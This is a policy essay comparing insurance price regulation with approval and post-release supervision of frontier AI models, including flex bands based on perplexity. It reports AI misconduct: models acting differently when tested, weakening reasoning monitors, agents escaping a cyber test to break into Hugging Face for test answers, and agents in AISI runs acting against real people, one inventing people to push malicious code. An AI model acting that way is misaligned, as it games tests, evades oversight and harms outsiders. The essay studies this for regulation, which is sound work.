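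A one-time approval relies on a model behaving after release much as it did during the test. A model that can recognize when it is being tested may behave differently after release, even if nobody changes it. Developers also update models and connect them to new tools, which creates situations that the original tests did not cover.

### Does supervision after release need less skill?

Observing a model in ordinary use avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. Monitoring can catch behaviour that no test provoked, and investigators can work from what the model did.

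But monitoring is getting harder too. Companies often use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). AISI found in its tests that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

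A developer's own research supports the concern. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, but called its two measures imperfect. Both studies suggest that a regulator shouldn't approve a model on the assumption that monitors will catch whatever the tests missed, though neither shows that monitoring has stopped working.

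Insurance is a useful comparison because some supervision after the fact is simple. If an insurer pays out only 40% of its premiums in claims for several years, an official can see with basic arithmetic that its prices deserve attention. Finding out whether the cause was luck, bad data or an unlawful variable requires someone who understands the model. Andrews warned insurers that an examination of their conduct after the fact can take years and cost a great deal, which made time spent on advance review look worthwhile.

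States with different filing systems already ask for much of the same evidence. According to Cole and colleagues, 24 states had adopted an NAIC bulletin by August 2025 and so expect insurers to document their AI systems and produce the records during investigations. The 24 include Pennsylvania, a prior approval state for car insurance, and Wisconsin, a use and file state. Cole and colleagues also propose yearly reports on where insurers use AI and whether they rely on vendors, because occasional surveys can't show how practices change.

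To investigate a harmful action, AI supervisors would need not only yearly reports but also records of the model's instructions, its actions and any changes the developer had made. They would also need specialists who could interpret those records. Better data can help specialists reach more reliable conclusions, but it can't replace them. Supervising a model after release may take more specialists than reviewing it beforehand, because the model can produce new evidence every day it is in use, whereas a review eventually ends.

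## Which insurance findings carry over to AI

A finding from insurance carries over to AI only if the conditions that produced it also exist in AI. An insurance price harms nobody until an insurer charges it, and a refund can usually correct a mistake, whereas a frontier model may cause harm before its release, and that harm may be hard to correct. The comparison depends on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | Insurance prices | Frontier models | What the difference favours |
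|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision can be reversed | Mostly true | True if the developer can switch the model off, false if anyone can download it | Approval before a permanent release |
| Competition disciplines the product without review | Largely true | True of price and quality, doubtful for safety | A compulsory check at either stage |
| Harm falls mainly on the buyer | Mostly true | Often false | Liability for ordinary harm, approval for harm too large to pay for |
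| The reviewer has an agreed quantity to measure | True | Not yet true | Supervision after release |
| The product stays the same after approval | True until the next filing | False | Continuing supervision |
| Harm begins only at release | True | False | Neither system, unless it also covers development |
| Firms can respond by moving elsewhere | True, but they leave their customers behind | True, and their models can still reach people in the place they left | Neither system, unless it controls access to customers or chips |

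How much these differences matter depends on the model. The chance of permanent harm could outweigh everything else for a model that might help cause a catastrophe, but it might hardly matter for one that writes advertisements.

### Mistakes, competition and outsiders

California's insurers paid back $1.3 billion after Proposition 103, so a state can undo an overcharge years later. A wrongly refused rate increase is harder to correct because insurers may leave the state, though companies did return to South Carolina once the rules changed. A developer can likewise switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that the public has downloaded or thieves have copied.

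Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that reacting afterwards may be too late for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Yet flying became safer as regulators learned from crashes. The argument for approval depends on the first AI disaster being too large to recover from, which is plausible for only a minority of models.

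In Illinois, car insurance prices stayed in line with claims without advance review, since overcharged drivers could switch companies. AI customers can also compare prices and abandon a model that gives poor answers. But they can't easily tell whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, and they have little reason to pay extra for one that wouldn't. Competition may even discourage caution, because a company that tightens its controls alone risks falling behind. OpenAI (2026) tightened its controls after the July break-in "at the cost of research velocity". Insurance contracts are a closer comparison for this kind of risk than insurance prices, because customers can't easily judge contracts in advance either, and states have often reviewed them more strictly than prices.

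A bad insurance price mostly hurts the person who pays it, but AI can hurt people who never chose to use it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no part in their test. By Shavell's reasoning, harm to outsiders doesn't by itself justify advance approval, because victims can often sue. Approval is better if the damage could exceed the developer's assets or nobody could trace it to the developer.

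### What the reviewer measures

Insurance reviewers may argue over whether claims will grow by 2% or 3% a year, but they agree on what a claim is, and they can compare the forecast with the result a few years later. AI reviewers have no equivalent quantity to forecast and check. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. But people often learn this only after a developer has trained or released the model, so laws use computing power as a substitute.

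That substitute is getting worse. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, often far fewer. According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included some of the most capable models in the world. California's law applies above 10²⁶ calculations, so some of the strongest models could fall outside it, depending on how officials count later stages of training.

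Testing capabilities directly would avoid this problem, but Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, judged that capability evaluations were "not on track" for their role in company commitments and government plans. The lack of a good measure weakens approval more than later supervision, because a reviewer has to predict what will happen, while an investigator can start from something that already has.

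The model may also change after the review. An insurer can't alter an approved pricing formula without a new filing, but AI developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that on a later capability score, GPT-4o got 127 and o3 got 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. A regulator's approval of the first-stage model would have been a poor guide to the finished one.

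### Two incidents that a release check would have missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents, AI systems that work through many steps on their own, broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test. Two METR staff members and a contractor from another research organisation investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

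OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the prototype. OpenAI had also removed some of the safeguards in customers' versions, so a check of those versions would not have covered the ones with fewer safeguards.

Earlier supervision might have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs, some of them weeks old, that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. If OpenAI had been required to report such events, an outside regulator would have had a chance to intervene, although it could also have missed their importance.

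On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

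AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. Customers could not buy the models in that form. AISI found no resulting harm and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, but it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Both incidents happened during the kind of testing that an approval system would require. Reviewing an insurance filing endangers no one, but testing a dangerous AI model can itself cause harm. AISI had no system designed to monitor this evaluation as it ran, and is now adding one. A law that required more tests without setting standards for containing them could increase the risk of harm from AI.

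Supervision that began only after release would have been no better than approval at release. Belfield proposes checks at several stages. A developer would first notify the government before a large training run and might later need permission for it, as researchers do for some high-risk biological experiments. Releasing the model would require a separate decision. Before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so the early check would mostly cover the developer's forecasts, security and plans for testing.

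The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record incidents of this kind systematically and to have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. This proposal would apply whether or not a model had been released. METR had already documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies.

A company can also have a model for a long time before releasing it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A rule triggered by release would leave such models unexamined for as long as the company did not release them.

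### What happens when companies leave

When an insurer leaves New Jersey, residents lose a supplier, but their cars and houses stay in the state, and the policies still on sale there must obey its rules. A developer that objects to one country's rules could train or release its model in another, and people in the first country might still download it or suffer an attack that uses it. A developer's departure can therefore leave residents without the protection the rules were meant to provide, as well as reduce the supply of models.

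Recall orders and fines, like approval requirements, are hard to enforce against a company with no offices or customers in the country. Belfield proposes controlling the hardware, with governments letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Countries without certified rules couldn't import the chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item on a list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

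Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. McCandlish's figures suggest that this is happening, though they cover only one company and include little information about the chips needed to run a model for millions of users.

AI companies may also have less reason to leave a market than insurers did. State Farm stopped selling new home policies in California when the permitted prices didn't cover its expected costs. A developer told to wait 30 days loses some sales, but it doesn't lose money on each customer it serves afterwards, so it would probably wait for access to a large market.

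### Is price control relevant to safety?

A sceptic could reject the whole comparison because a price reviewer decides how to divide money between a company and its customers, while a safety reviewer decides whether to expose people to a danger. Insurers left the strictest states because regulators held prices too low, and none of the AI laws or bills described here would set a price. On this view, those departures and the small savings from prior approval are both irrelevant to AI. More importantly, these studies did not measure how often advance review kept a dangerous product off the market, which is the main benefit that supporters expect from AI approval.

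Some problems can arise whenever a company needs permission, whether to change an insurance rate or to release an AI model. Applications can be delayed, small companies have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of preparing them, and the officials who decide may lack the necessary skill or want a job in the industry.

The insurance evidence is a good guide to the kinds of problem to expect in AI regulation, but a less reliable guide to their size. Some of the delay in insurance was deliberate. California's insurance department approved no car insurance rate filings for more than two years, apparently because of its views about prices. Regulators also put off rate increases before elections because voters dislike paying more. Voters have no obvious reason to resent the release of a chatbot, and an official who approves AI models might worry more about causing a disaster than about causing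 a delay.

The burden on small firms may also be lighter at first. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, since only a few companies can afford to train one. If training gets cheaper and the legal threshold doesn't change, less wealthy developers will cross it and have to do the same paperwork.

| Insurance finding | Does it carry over? | Why |
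|---|---|---|
| Waiting times vary widely among states with the same type of law | Yes | They depend partly on staff and on the quality of applications |
| The name of a law is a poor guide to what officials do | Yes | China's filing rules already work as approval in practice |
| Product review costs small firms more relative to their sales | Yes, but the size is unknown | Part of the cost is the same however much a company sells |
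| Electronic filing lowers the cost of review | Probably | Governments could share documents and test results |
| Officials who later join the industry supervise it less strictly | Probably, under either system | Frontier companies want to hire people with the same skills |
| Elections delay unpopular decisions | Partly | The direction depends on what voters would blame officials for |
| Rigid rules do more harm when conditions change | Yes | AI thresholds can become outdated faster than insurance formulas |
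| Prior approval slightly lowers unit prices | No | Safety approval doesn't set prices |
| Suppressed prices drive insurers away and enlarge residual markets | No | These effects come from selling at a loss |
| Subsidies for risky drivers may increase claims | No | Safety approval doesn't make one customer subsidise another |
| Losses in strict states raise prices in lenient ones | No | This requires limits on prices in the strict states |

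Delay may matter more in AI than in insurance because models go out of date quickly. Prior approval of car insurance rates took 94 days on average in the jurisdictions that Milliman listed. If a review of Anthropic's August model had taken that long, it would have ended around the time of the company's November model.

### Flex rating, deadlines and recall for AI

States have spent decades trying systems between full approval and no review, and three of their rules have fairly direct equivalents for AI.

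Under flex rating, a developer would need approval only for a large jump in capability. It could release smaller improvements after notifying the regulator, which would leave scarce specialists free to review the models most likely to pose new dangers. But developers would have a reason to stay just under the limit, as California's insurers do when they request rate increases of 6.9%. They could also divide one large improvement into several small ones. To prevent this, the regulator could compare each new model with the last one it approved instead of the last one released.

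Under a deemer provision, a model would count as approved if the agency had not decided by a deadline. Mark and Scher expect that ordinary administrative procedures may prove too slow for AI, so a deadline would protect developers from an agency that never decides. They also think American courts would probably accept an approval system, partly because its procedures can protect a developer who objects, and a deadline would be one such protection.

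Treating a regulator's silence as full approval makes more sense for an insurance price than for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If the government misses its deadline, it could let the developer offer the model to a limited group of users and delay wider release until it decides. This would resemble the limited release that Guerreiro and colleagues favour. The review period should start only when the application is complete, because otherwise companies could gain by submitting too little information for the government to judge the model.

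File and use would let a developer release a model after giving notice, but the regulator could order a recall. The EU's rules for the most capable models already come close to this. File and use would work best for models that run on the developer's own computers, because the company could withdraw access within hours. A recall power would be nearly useless for a model that anyone can download, so the government would need to decide whether to allow such a model before its release.

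### One developer with three models

Suppose a regulator has approved a model that scores 150 on some measure of capability, and the law sets a band of 5 points. The developer now has a minor update that scores 152, a major new model that scores 162, and a model that scores 165 and will be used only for the developer's own research.

| Model | Flex rating | Prior approval with a 60-day deadline | File and use with recall |
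|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update (+2) | Notice, then release | Waits up to 60 days | Notice, then release |
| Major model (+12) | Needs approval | Waits up to 60 days, then limited release if the regulator is silent | Notice, then release; the regulator may recall it |
| Internal model (+15) | No check | No check | No check |

The last row assumes that the law applies only at release. The most capable model, which is still internal, would then get no check under any of the three systems, even though the developer might be using it in risky tests or to help build its successor. If the law instead applied when employees began using a model, that model would need approval under the first two systems and notice under file and use.

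The 60-day wait makes the least sense for the minor update. If the developer replaces such updates every 90 days, the wait to check a 2-point change could use up two thirds of the update's useful life.

It also becomes easy to see when a developer splits a large change into smaller updates. The developer could reach 162 through three updates of 4 points each, and each would stay inside the band if the regulator compared it with the version just before it. If the regulator compared each update with the approved model, the second would score 8 points above that model and need approval.

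### Where to set the band

The example assumes that everyone accepts the capability score. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, could in principle serve as that score. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models. Under his proposal, companies would agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

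To calculate it, a tester shows the model some text and records the probability it gave to each word, or part of a word, that came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to what came next)

A lower number means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's results of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used this formula with natural logarithms, the typical probability rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50%.

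A 7% increase in an insurance rate means that customers pay 7% more on average, but a fall of 0.07 in log-perplexity has no such fixed meaning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity values. A regulator would therefore have little basis for choosing between a band of 0.03 and one of 0.10.

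Perplexity also barely changed for long periods. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that time to later stages of training. Under a perplexity band, OpenAI could have released models with much of that progress by notifying the regulator, without prior approval.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own figures, but identified three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit, the most basic being that it ignores reinforcement learning. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI models. They show how two flex bands, both starting from GPT-4o's score of 127, could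 require approval for different models.

| Model | Perplexity compared with GPT-4o | Capability score | Under a perplexity band | Under a 12-point capability band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 | Approval, if the fall is large enough | Notice |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 | Notice | Approval |
| o3 | About the same | 149 | Notice | Approval |

Both results are open to question. Kaplan's scores come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and a single score may fail to show the particular skill that makes a model dangerous. But a rule that stops GPT-4.5 and allows the more capable o3 is hard to defend.

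Kaplan also warned that a developer could very easily make its model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. An insurer can exaggerate its forecast too, but a reviewer can check the forecast against claims the insurer has already paid.

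The third drawback is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of misalignment, and says there is evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Similarly, Butler suggests that strict review of insurance contracts might move new ideas to the financial markets.

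Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies. Different developers divide text into different units and train on different data, so models with the same score may differ in ability. A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing each model only with earlier ones from the same developer, which is the only comparison a flex band requires.

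Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that concern governments, but a developer can't measure them until it has trained the model. Perplexity can be measured earlier, after the first stage of training, so a regulator could use it to decide whether to examine the model more closely before training continues.

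Larsen and colleagues conclude that perplexity limits would be useful, but less useful than other ways to slow development, and could be part of a wider system. Under a flex rule, a government could require approval whenever any of several measures exceeded its band. Developers would find it harder to stay within every band, but the regulator would have to review more harmless models with the same small group of specialists.
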